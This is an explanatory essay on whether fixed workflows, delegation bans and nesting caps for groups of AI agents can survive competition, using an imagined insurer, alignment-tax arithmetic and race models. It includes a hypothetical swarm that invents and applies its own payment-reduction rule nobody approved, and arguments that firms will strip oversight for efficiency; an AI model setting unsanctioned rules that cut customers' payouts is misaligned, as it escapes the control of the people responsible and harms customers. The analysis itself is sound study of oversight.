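# Whether Limits on Groups of AI Agents Can Survive Competition Between Firms

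## What fixed workflows, delegation bans and agent swarms are

An AI agent is a language model that can use software as well as write text, and that keeps working until it judges its task done. Firms use agents to answer customers, write program code and process documents, and they often put several agents on one task. Many firms decide beforehand how the work will be divided. Their staff write out the steps in ordinary program code, or forbid an agent to start other agents. Other systems leave the division to the models. People disagree about whether such limits can last if groups of agents without them prove cheaper or more capable.

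### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in a text prompt, produces text in response, and stops. By itself, it has no memory from one call to the next, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for Claude, the company's family of models. Tokens matter for cost and memory, as Dartmouth's *AI Tokens General Guide* explains. Vendors mostly charge by the token. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* gives standard prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, an insurance file of 35,000 characters, or roughly 10,000 tokens, costs eight cents to read once and $1.60 if twenty agents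 each read it.

The limit on a model's memory is its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time. Current flagship Claude models hold up to a million tokens, which Anthropic equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Even windows this large fill up, and answers can get worse as they do, according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*. One reason to use several agents is that each has its own window, reads only what its part of the job needs, and returns a summary.

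A tool is an action that the model can request from the software around it, such as reading a file, searching the web or issuing a refund. The model writes a structured request, the software carries it out, and the result goes into the context window. Starting another agent is also a tool, and Anthropic's *Glossary* for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lists it beside reading a file and running a command. So a delegation ban, a rule that an agent may not create other agents or hand work to them, can consist largely of leaving that tool off the list the agent is given.

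The software around the model is the harness. It supplies the tools, memory, permissions and limits, and it runs the loop that makes a model into an agent. In the loop described in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats. Hugging Face notes that some people reserve "harness" for the part that runs the loop and call the instructions and tool descriptions a "scaffold", while United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* uses "harness" for all the software and configuration through which a model receives context and acts. The broader sense suits the question of limits better because it covers nearly all of them. A tightly restricted system and a free one can contain the same model, and a firm can often move from one to the other by changing a setting.

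### Workflows and agents

*Building effective agents*, published by Anthropic's Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang in December 2024, distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, model calls and tools follow a path set in advance by program code, while an agent directs its own process and decides which tools to use and when.

Take an imaginary insurer that wants models to handle claims for storm damage to houses. As a workflow, the process might have five steps:

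1. A model reads the customer's form and fills in a record: policy number, date, kind of damage, sum claimed.
2. A model compares the record with the policy and states whether the policy covers the damage.
3. A model looks for signs of fraud.
4. A model works out the payment.
5. A model drafts a letter to the customer, which a member of staff approves.

Code passes the output of each step to the next and can run simple checks in between, such as whether the policy number exists. The models do all the reading and judging, but no model can skip the fraud check or add a sixth step.

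Not every system called a "workflow" works this way. Schluntz and Zhang also use the term for a design in which a central model works out the subtasks as it goes and gives them to other models. Claude Code now offers "dynamic workflows", which Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* defines as scripts that the model itself writes. A *fixed* workflow is a narrower category in which people write the path in advance, and the model fills in the steps but cannot change them.

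### From strict designs to loose ones

Several designs lie between the insurer's five steps and a group of agents that organises itself. The table orders them from strict to loose.

| Design | Who decides the order of work | How many agents run | What a reviewer can know before a run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed chain of steps | People, in code | None in the strict sense; one model call per step | Every step and its place in the order |
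| Fixed workflow with branches | People write the branches; a model or an ordinary classifier picks one for each case | None in the strict sense; one or more calls per step | Every possible path, but not which case will take it |
| One agent that may not delegate | The agent | One | The tools and the stopping rule |
| Lead agent with subagents that may not delegate | The lead divides the task; each subagent orders its own part | The lead and as many subagents as it starts, up to any cap | That there are two layers and that every subagent answers to the lead |
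| Nested subagents under a depth limit | Agents on every layer; all but the lowest can also divide their work among others | Anything up to the ceiling that the caps allow | The greatest number of layers, and sometimes of agents |
| Swarm | The agents, during the run | Tens to thousands | The goal, the tools and the budget |

The first four are constrained designs, in that each rests on a fixed workflow, a delegation ban or both.

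Branches add only a little freedom to a workflow. The insurer could send small claims down a short path and suspicious ones down a long path, or have three models vote on whether a claim looks fraudulent, and a reviewer could still draw the whole system on one sheet of paper. A single agent changes more, because it chooses the order of its steps. It might read the policy before the form, or go back to the form after working out the payment, so nobody can list the sequences in advance. People can instead fix the list of tools and a point at which the loop must stop, such as a maximum number of rounds.

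A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* says that most subagents in Claude Code start without the earlier conversation. They work from a message in which the lead agent summarises the task, and they return a summary. The lead agent therefore writes part of a subagent's instructions, possibly without any person reading it.

Nesting depth is the number of layers of agents a system allows below the main one. Claude Code's default in November 2026 was three. The harness generally withholds the tool for starting agents from subagents in the lowest allowed layer, so they do the work themselves. Setting the depth to 1 gives the two-layer design in the table. OpenClaw, another agent system, works in a similar way and also limits each agent to five active "children" by default. A depth limit alone doesn't cap the total number of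 agents, but three layers with at most five children per agent allow no more than 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 agents at once below the main one.

"Swarm" is the least precise of these terms. Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, applies it to any coordinated team of agents, including a lead agent with a few teammates in assigned roles. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* uses it more narrowly for dozens to thousands of agents that create their own structure to suit the task, unlike the strict hierarchies of 2025. The narrower meaning is more useful here because a fixed workflow prevents agents from creating their own structure.

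In one experiment with such a structure, Anthropic set 1,000 agents to put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form, as the Russian site iXBT reported in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). Anthropic named one agent the lead and the other 999 helpers, and gave them no scheme for coordinating. Within ten minutes the lead had built five tables in a shared database, for handing out tasks, posting plans, exchanging notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work. It first divided the statements to be proved among groups of 16 or 17 agents, and later moved about 750 helpers onto a single hard statement. By then helpers were creating subtasks themselves and taking them without waiting for the lead. The subtasks for the hard statement formed a tree of 2,418 items, up to ten levels deep.

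Those ten levels consisted of tasks. The number of agents stayed at the 1,000 that people had set, and the helpers passed work to one another through the database. A limit on nesting depth or a rule against starting new agents would not have stopped this. Only the other half of a delegation ban, the rule against handing work to existing agents, would have done so.

### How many agents, and who decides the structure

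Systems don't necessarily become looser as they grow, although the range from strict to loose makes it look that way. The number of agents is one variable, and whether people or models decide the structure is another.

The insurer could run its five steps on 4,000 claims at once, with a separate agent for each step of each claim. That would be 20,000 agents, and a person would have chosen where each one goes. The insurer could also give one claim to a single agent and let the model make every decision about how to handle it.

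In Anthropic's own product, the larger groups of agents have less freedom, because code fixes the order of their work. Its documentation for dynamic workflows compares the ways of running several agents by what controls the plan. When a lead agent decides turn by turn what happens next, the typical scale is a few subagents at a time or a handful of teammates. When a script contains the plan, one run can use dozens to hundreds of agents, up to a cap of 1,000.

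The same feature makes it harder to say who decides, because a model writes the script. Depending on the settings, a person may see the planned phases and read the script before approving it, or the run may start at once. Either way, the model chooses the structure before the work begins, in a form that someone can inspect, save and run again. For a reviewer, this is closer to the insurer's five steps than to the Fermat experiment, provided that somebody reads the script.

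Comparisons between designs can confuse the effect of the number of agents with the effect of who decides how the work is structured. If a thousand self-organising agents do better than a single agent, the extra agents may account for all of the difference, and a thousand agents in a fixed workflow might have done as well. Only a test that holds the number of agents (or better, the number of tokens) constant can show how much the freedom to choose a structure helps. Caps on total or simultaneous agents limit the number, while a fixed workflow limits who decides the structure. A delegation ban on a lone agent holds the number at one and leaves the order of work entirely to the model.

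### What the limits are for

Firms want predictable behaviour, and Schluntz and Zhang give this as the main reason to choose a workflow when a task is well defined. Two similar claims take the same route through the insurer's five steps, whichever day they arrive. Extra agents reduce predictability even in fairly strict designs. Anthropic warns that each one adds another source of unexpected behaviour.

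Controlling spending is the easiest purpose to quantify. If each of the five steps reads 10,000 tokens and writes at most 1,000, a claim costs no more than 60 cents at the prices above, and the insurer knows this before the first claim arrives. An agent in a loop has no such limit. Groups can be worse, because agents that share a store of notes may react to each other's entries indefinitely, using up tokens without getting closer to an answer. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends explicit stopping rules, such as a time budget or a halt after several rounds with no new findings. The cap of 1,000 agents in dynamic workflows exists to stop runaway loops.

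Limiting the actions an agent can take limits the damage from a mistake. Anthropic gives the example of a subagent that reviews documents and has tools only for reading and searching them, so it cannot alter a file by accident. In the insurer's case, no model in the first four steps needs a tool that sends letters or moves money.

The last purpose is a traceable chain of responsibility, which is part of auditability. Auditability is how far an outsider can establish afterwards what a system did, why, and who was responsible. If a customer disputes a payment, the insurer can open the record of step four, see what went in and what came out, and name the manager who approved that step. Harnesses for looser designs are designed to keep some of this chain. According to Anthropic, Claude Code marks a subagent's report so that any approval in it does not count as the user's approval. OpenClaw records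 each agent's role and scope of control when the agent starts.

Now suppose the insurer hands its 4,000 storm claims to a swarm with only the goal of settling them correctly under the policies by Friday. The agents might sort the claims by street, assign forty agents to roof damage, and keep shared notes. One agent notes that a certain roofing firm's invoices look inflated. Others read the note and start reducing the payment on every claim that includes an invoice from that firm. This may detect fraud better than step three did, or it may be unfair to several hundred customers. Either way, the insurer now has a rule that nobody there wrote or approved. To explain a low payment to a customer, it would have to trace the note, the agents that read it and how they interpreted it. Anthropic acknowledges in its guide that tracing gets harder when one event sets off a cascade across several agents,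 and that outcomes become less predictable when they arise from the agents' interactions.

The insurer could still keep two of the four protections, however. It could cap the swarm's budget and withhold the tool that moves money, because a harness can impose both without fixing the order in which the agents work. Predictable handling and a clear line of responsibility depend much more on people choosing the structure, so a firm that lets the models choose it has to get those two protections some other way.

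## The view that competition will remove the constraints

A fixed workflow protects the insurer, but it may settle fewer claims correctly than a group of agents that chooses its own structure. People who expect competition to remove such limits think that even a careful firm that values this protection can give it up because keeping it means losing business.

### What a limit costs

The argument starts from the alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time a developer or user gives up by choosing the safer system. An aligned system does what the people responsible for it intend. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum where many alignment researchers publish, describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, the safer system works just as well and nobody has a reason to deploy a less safe one. If the tax is total, a system made safe is useless. For cases in between, the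 entry describes two approaches, which it credits to the researcher Paul Christiano. Companies and governments can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can lower it until developers are willing. Holders of the competition view are pessimistic about the first approach, so they expect limits on agents to last only where the tax is very small.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned system. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' time and payments to people who rate a model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before the system is ready to use. Leike was writing about training models, but all three taxes also apply to a fixed workflow.

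Leike measures lost performance by how much extra computation the safer system needs to make up for it. If the system must always do a task twice and keep the better result, the tax is 100%. Suppose the insurer's workflow handles 80% of claims correctly at 50 cents each. If its mistakes are random, and someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one, running it twice raises the rate to 96% and the cost to one dollar per claim. But a fixed workflow can also fail because it has only five steps and a claim needs a sixth, such as a call to the roofer. Repeating the workflow any number of times won't fix that. Extra computation therefore can't make up the loss on these claims, which are the ones where a swarm could help most.

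The development tax is the staff time spent mapping the process, writing it as code and rewriting it whenever the policy wording changes. The tax per claim falls as the number of claims rises. If the work costs $20,000, that is $5 per claim for 4,000 storm claims but five cents per claim for 400,000. Leike makes a similar point about InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions. It cost perhaps 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was based on, but most of that expense would have been the same for a model ten times larger. A delegation ban has almost no development tax, since it can be as simple as leaving one tool off a list.

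Delay hurts most when work arrives suddenly. If an insurer needs six weeks after a storm to design and test a workflow, its customers wait with damaged roofs, while a rival can hand its claims to a swarm on the first morning. But the delay shrinks with practice. OpenAI needed about nine months for the alignment steps on GPT-3 and later about three, because it could reuse code and data. An insurer can likewise reuse its workflow after the next storm.

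In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes between competitiveness on cost, performance and date. The distinction is useful for agents because a constraint can reduce both performance and cost. A fixed workflow may succeed less often than a swarm but be much cheaper to run, so a firm has to weigh the lower success rate against the saving.

### When one firm keeps the limit

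Take a single task and compare the firm's expected profit under the two designs. Under either one, the firm earns the value of a success times the chance of success, and subtracts the running cost and its share of the expected harm. Under the constrained design it may also earn something from buyers who insist on the constraint. Subtracting one profit from the other gives the condition for keeping the limit:

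*extra running cost of the swarm + (share of harm the firm bears × loss × added chance of harm) + revenue from buyers who require the constraint ≥ value of the swarm's extra successes*

In a hypothetical example, a successful task is worth $20. The constrained design succeeds 80% of the time and costs $0.50 per task, while the swarm succeeds 90% of the time and costs $2.50. A serious failure causes a loss of $10,000, and using the swarm raises the chance of one by 2 in 10,000 per task. The firm bears 10% of the loss, and no buyer pays extra for the constraint.

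The swarm's extra successes are then worth $2.00 (10% of $20). Keeping the limit saves the firm $2.00 in running costs and avoids $0.20 in expected harm (10% × $10,000 × 0.0002), so the firm keeps it and is 20 cents better off.

| Case | Extra running cost | Harm the firm expects to pay for | Total in favour of the limit | Value of extra successes | What the firm does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
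| Starting prices, firm bears 10% of harm | $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.20 | $2.00 | Keeps the limit |
| Model prices halve, firm bears 10% | $1.00 | $0.20 | $1.20 | $2.00 | Drops it |
| Model prices halve, firm bears all harm | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 | Keeps the limit |

In the middle row, the firm gains 80 cents on every task by dropping the limit, while other people bear an extra $1.80 of expected harm. The firm has calculated correctly, given the costs it bears. At those prices, it would keep the limit only if it bore at least half the harm.

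The starting choice is also fragile, since a fall of just over 10% in model prices would change it. The fivefold difference in running cost is an assumption, but a plausible one. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Anthropic's multi-agent research product used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent.

Cheaper models won't necessarily lead firms to drop the limits, because models also get better. If the constrained design succeeded 95% of the time and the swarm 97%, the extra successes would be worth only 40 cents, and the firm would keep the limit even if models cost half as much. The competition view therefore holds only if the gap in success rates persists as models improve. The best reason to expect this is that firms move on to harder work once the easy work is reliable. A swarm's advantage might disappear on storm claims and reappear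 in a dispute over a collapsed warehouse, where nobody can list the steps beforehand.

Harder work is also usually worth more. At $200 a task, with the original success rates and prices, the extra successes are worth $20. The left side would come to only $4 even if the firm paid for all the harm, so the firm would drop the limit. Dropping it might leave society better off, unless the possible loss grows with the value of the work, as it probably does for warehouses.

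### From one firm to a market

Competition makes an extra success worth more than $20 if customers leave insurers that pay late or wrongly, because the success also brings future business. A total above $22 would change the result in the first row of the table. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, especially for companies that sell access to models, because their customers can switch easily.

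Leike offers a possible example in OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with conservative safety measures that also interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. This is weak evidence, as Leike acknowledges, because the products differed in other respects.

The general idea behind this view is structural risk, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe in *Thinking About Risks From AI* as risk that arises from the incentives and situation of many actors rather than from one actor's error or malice. Changing the motives or access of the person responsible can prevent misuse, and making an engineer more careful can prevent an accident, but changing one party's behaviour barely reduces a structural risk. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become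 so steep than what set off the slide.

The main example given for this view is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that system off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Like a delegation ban, the brake was a working limit that staff could switch off. However, some of the pressure came from inside the company, and managers at a firm with no rivals may also need to impress someone.

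The argument can be modeled as a game between two insurers, who each decide whether to keep the limit. The table shows invented annual profits in millions of dollars, listing the first insurer's profit first.

| | Second insurer keeps the limit | Second insurer drops the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First insurer keeps the limit** | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| **First insurer drops the limit** | 13, 5 | 8, 8 |

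If both insurers keep the limit, each makes 10. An insurer that drops it alone settles more claims correctly, takes customers and makes 13, leaving 5 for the other. If both drop it, neither has an advantage, price cuts pass the gains on to customers, and well-publicised mistakes make people trust both companies less, so each makes 8. Whatever the other insurer does, dropping the limit pays better (13 instead of 10, or 8 instead of 5). This is the prisoner's dilemma, so even managers who understand it perfectly will drop the limit, and each company will make 8 although both would prefer 10.

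The dilemma depends on the assumption that each firm makes only 8 when both use the swarm. If the swarm gained each firm more than competition took away, both might make 12, and the firms would face no dilemma. Any losers would then be outside the two companies. To the extent that lower prices explain the fall from 10 to 8, customers gain what the firms lose. The table therefore shows why a firm might give up a limit that it would like everyone to keep, but not that the public would be worse off, which depends on how much harm the swarms cause.

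The pressure also depends on how many firms compete. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus that level, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its project ends in disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level. When nobody knows how capable any team is, each team cuts safety until the better chance of winning no longer outweighs the added risk. Each team's safety level is then μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is how much each team minds another's success, and μ is the range of capability between teams. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving e reduces the chance with two teams to zero.

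Applied to AI agents, the formula suggests that firms will drop limits first in crowded markets where competitors have similar technical ability. The comparison is loose because the formula describes a race with only one winner, while dozens of firms can succeed in an insurance market.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such races. Paired participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward. Unsafe moved the player 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate reward, but added to the player's own risk of a setback. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the most robust predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Falling behind also made people more likely to choose Unsafe.

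Those findings were exploratory, and the data supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. This weakens the case for preserving limits by making firms pay for harm, since players in the game bore the risk they took. A company with actuaries and lawyers would presumably respond more to a change in risk than the participants did.

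### Firms that fail and firms that copy

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone calculates. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. Designs for groups of agents meet all three conditions because firms run different designs, next year's version is usually an edited copy of this year's, and a design that does well attracts users.

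In Hendrycks's scenario, people check the systems' output carefully at first. Months or years pass without any need for correction, and firms remove the oversight "in the name of efficiency". Companies that resist lose out to those that don't, and companies with less capable designs copy better ones. Hendrycks also argues that selection will produce selfish AI systems, but the argument that competition will remove limits on agents doesn't depend on that.

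Competition can remove a limit by bankrupting the firms that keep it or by leading them to copy rivals that have loosened it, and copying is much faster. A limit has to be expensive to bankrupt a firm. In the middle row of the worked example, the firm that keeps the limit gives up 80 cents on a $20 task, or 4%, which an insurer with loyal customers or cheap offices could absorb for years. Copying requires only that managers notice a rival doing better, and it may take an afternoon, since a firm can often loosen a design by changing a setting. If the competition view is right, the evidence will appear in firms' settings long before it appears in bankruptcies.

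Copying is also biased, because benefits are easier to see than rare harms. Suppose a firm tries the swarm from the worked example on 1,000 tasks. It can expect about 100 extra successes and has about an 82% chance of no additional serious failures, so its managers will probably see the benefit and none of the harm. Across a million tasks, the same swarm would add about 200 serious failures and $2 million in losses. A short trial can therefore mislead even a firm that would pay for all the harm.

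After a visible disaster, firms can instead copy cautious designs, because managers come to want them. Hendrycks's historical evidence points towards looser designs, however. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later turned to deep learning, which produced systems such as AlphaZero and then large language models, and lost much of that transparency. They had an enormous gain in performance to justify the loss. A firm that chooses a swarm over a fixed workflow may gain only ten percentage points in performance, or nothing at all.

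### Whether agents need people to organise them

Firms once had a selfish reason to organise their agents by hand, because the agents did badly otherwise. In August 2025 Epoch AI predicted that rigid multi-agent designs would fade as models learned to coordinate for themselves. Its example was Anthropic's research product, whose instructions specified the roles of particular subagents and how many to start. Epoch AI compared such instructions to "let's think step by step", a phrase people added to prompts until better training made it unnecessary. Developers can train models to work together by trial and error, and an agent in the middle of a task has more information about how to divide it than someone who wrote the instructions beforehand. The prediction draws on the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general learning with more computing power tends to overtake methods with human knowledge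 built in.

The same reasoning applies to management. Much of management exists because organisations consist of people, who have aims of their own, forget or prefer not to pass information on, and take time to brief. Agents have fewer of these problems. They don't compete for promotion, and they can exchange far more messages than any manager could read. A group of agents may therefore need less careful design than a company does, and working out that design may take less time than the years once expected. By the autumn of 2026, coding agents were often deciding for themselves how many helpers to start.

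Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a small test of designed structure, in which groups of agents built a computer game under three kinds of instruction. Some groups had to form their own teams, some received prescribed types of team, and some took assignments from an agent that the researchers had named chief executive. The games were bad in every case, and prescribing a structure made little difference.

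Anthropic also predicts that institutions where agents "outcompete on speed or cost will become agent-only". This prediction is about removing people, not fixed steps. The insurer's workflow would become agent-only if people stopped approving the letters, even if all five steps stayed in place. But the pressure is the same in both cases, and Anthropic, which sells the agents, calls the trend hard to slow.

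The argument above is about structure as a way of getting good work out of agents. The insurer's steps also protect it and its customers, and better coordination among agents doesn't provide that protection. While agents need the structure to do well, a firm gets the protection at no extra cost. Once they no longer need it, the firm has to want the protection enough to pay for it separately.

### Four premises

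The competition view depends on four premises: that the swarm performs enough better to justify its cost, that most of the harm falls on people outside the firm, that a firm can drop the limit alone, and that nothing binds all firms at once.

The performance gap between freer and more constrained groups of agents is easy to overstate, because the freer group often has more tokens to spend or more places to search. When Anthropic had agents search for software flaws, its self-organising agents found 266 and its independent agents found 21. But the self-organising agents used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half the flaws they found were outside the core code, which was all Anthropic let the independent agents search. Within the core code, the two methods cost about the same per flaw.

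Firms may hold back without any rule if one disaster would ruin them all. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety advances at a steady pace. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern neither firm gains by leaving). At intermediate risk, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk, only restraint is. The insurers are at the low-risk end, where the model predicts a race, because one company's unfair payments don't destroy the other. The high-risk end fits developers who fear losing control of their most advanced systems.

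Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A rival's delegation settings are similarly hard to see from outside. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite effect in their two-team example, where the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when teams know their own capabilities or everyone's. The models differ in timing. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so knowing capabilities mainly helps them judge when cutting corners is to their advantage, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep responding to each other, so each can see the other speed up and do the same.

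Whether a firm can drop a limit on its own depends on who set it. An insurer can change a default in its own software, but it can't easily change a cap that the vendor has built into the harness. The competitive pressure then moves to the vendor, which may lose the insurer to a less strict competitor. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI developers, similarly describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI progress.

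Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, similarly warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Anthropic had hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, and Amodei now thinks developers must also slow the growth of capabilities. Both texts concern the speed of AI development rather than delegation settings, so they support the view only by analogy.

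Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market can't afford a significant tax if nobody enforces universal standards, so the argument depends on the premise that nothing binds all firms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that legislatures, agencies and courts often change the incentives of every firm in a country, although regulators may lack the resources and competence to do it well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems as things that can keep competition from reducing safety. In the third row of the worked example, liability alone is enough for the firm to keep the limit, without any law that requires it.

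### Limits that pay for themselves

A constraint may also impose no tax, or a negative one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that some safety techniques also make a system more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. The technique makes answers less toxic, but the leading developers adopted it largely because it also makes models more useful. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* (2025) goes further and argues that alignment research is likely to be key to keeping a competitive edge.

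Some limits on agents plainly save a firm more money than they cost. An insurer's check that a policy number exists costs almost nothing and prevents payments to people who aren't customers. A cap on the number of subagents saves money if a model tends to start fifty of them for a simple job. No rival can put pressure on the insurer by removing limits like these.

Readers of the 2024 essay raised an objection that matters more for agents than for training. One pointed out that developers could train for helpful answers without also training for harmless ones, and probably lose no capability. Another held that a tax remains as long as some safety measures cost something, however much the others earn. A firm can likewise keep some of the constraints in a design and drop others. The insurer could keep the policy-number check and the cap on subagents, but let the agents write their own rules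 for reducing payments. Customers who received too little would bear most of the cost.

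## The view that simpler designs win on cost and reliability

Many people who build agents for a living doubt that freer groups usually do better. In their experience, one agent or a few under tight control can handle most work, and extra agents mainly add expense and mistakes. If they are right, a firm that cares only about profit will restrain its agents anyway, and firms that don't will lose out to those that do.

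### What extra agents cost

In Anthropic's testing, systems with several agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. They used more because each agent needs its own copy of the background information, and the agents also write messages to coordinate and summarise results for one another.

In the earlier worked example, the swarm cost five times as much to run. The firm would keep the limit if that multiple were 4.6 or higher, and drop it if the multiple were lower. Anthropic's range extends well above and below 4.6, so token costs alone aren't enough to support the builders' case. It also depends on the extra agents bringing few extra successes.

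Much of the expense is repeated reading, because the harness resends an agent's whole context on every round of the loop. In *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), the model-testing company Vals AI had agents build web applications alone and in teams, and the teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much. In the most expensive setup, the subagents read a median of 224 million tokens per application and the lead agent read 17 million. A single agent doing the same job read 55 million.

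Extra agents also take staff time. Anthropic has seen teams spend months on elaborate designs, only to find that prompting one agent better worked just as well. For those teams the alignment tax was negative, since the simpler design was cheaper to develop and run. Extra agents don't reliably save time either. They can work in parallel, but they use so much more computation in total that the job often takes longer. One Anthropic customer found a single agent about twice as fast as its multi-agent system.

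Vendors now recommend simpler designs in their product advice. *Subagents*, from the database company ClickHouse, tells users to avoid subagents for trivial calls and to use a predefined chain of agents when the route is fixed. Anthropic's *Build an orchestration mode* recommends keeping large fan-outs for work that justifies the cost. Anthropic earns money on every token, so its advice to use fewer deserves some trust.

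### Lost context and conflicting decisions

The best-known statement of the view is *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* by Walden Yan (2025), a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Yan imagines a lead agent that must build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. The lead agent assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and produces scenery from Super Mario Bros., while the second produces a bird that moves nothing like the original. The lead agent then has to combine the two faulty pieces.

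Copying the original request to both subagents doesn't solve this, because the lead may have learned a lot from the conversation and its tools before dividing the work. Yan therefore recommended sharing the full record of what each agent has done. Even that fails if the subagents work at the same time, because neither can see what the other is deciding. Every action involves small, unstated decisions, so one subagent's bird and the other's background can each be fine but clash in style.

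The insurer could run into both problems on a single claim. Suppose one subagent reads the customer's letters and reports "roof damage, storm, covered". Its summary omits the customer's remark that the roof had leaked since the previous winter, so the subagent that calculates the payment does not receive this information. Two other subagents assess the roof and the furniture after storms on two successive nights. The one assessing the roof treats both nights as a single event, while the one assessing the furniture assigns that damage to the second night. The customer ends up paying the deductible twice, although neither of these two subagents made an obvious mistake.

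Anthropic compares such losses to the game of telephone. In one of its experiments, agents assigned the roles of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work. The company advises dividing work by the information it requires rather than by type. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons for the design. But research on Asian and European markets can go to two agents that don't need to communicate.

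Large firms tend to divide work among agents the wrong way because they copy their own departments. Diane Sarkis's article *Building agents* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes companies where each team builds its own subagent and a central team adds a coordinator. These companies can end up with hundreds of overlapping subagents that nobody in particular owns, and with central instructions that contradict each other because every team has added a sentence. Sarkis recommends merging many of these subagents into one agent. That agent starts with short descriptions of its tools and "skills" (packages of specialist instructions) and loads the full versions only when it needs them.

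In comparisons at several large customers, a single agent of this kind frequently gave better results than a team of subagents, often at lower cost. This testimony is useful, but it is hard to weigh without figures for how often the single agent did better. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) points out that the article reporting these comparisons names no customers and promotes Anthropic's own migration tools.

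Neubig's *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* makes a strong case for using a single agent but allows an exception when agents act for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested that situation with simulated users who had to share something, such as a budget or a group order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. But some users, such as opposing sides in a lawsuit, would be unlikely to accept a shared agent.

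### How errors add up, and what a check changes

Small errors have many chances to occur in a long task. If a job has twenty steps and each goes right 98% of the time, all twenty go right about 67% of the time (0.98^20). Handoffs between agents add steps to the job, and information can be lost at each one.

Checking the work along the way changes the calculation a great deal. Suppose a check catches 90% of errors and never raises a false alarm, and the system gets one chance to redo whatever fails.

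| Where the check happens | Chance that all twenty steps are right | Steps redone on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 67% | 0 |
| Once at the end, and the whole job is redone | 87% | 6 |
| After every step, and only that step is redone | 95% | 0.4 |
| After every step, but the check catches only half of errors | 81% | 0.2 |

Checking each step is better than checking once at the end, and it wastes much less work. If each check uses as many tokens as the step before it, total token use only doubles, which is less than the low end of Anthropic's range for extra agents.

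A fixed workflow makes such checks easy to write because people know beforehand what each step should produce. The insurer's second step, for example, must produce a statement on whether the policy covers the damage, and code can check that the statement is there. Nobody knows beforehand whether a free agent will take such a step.

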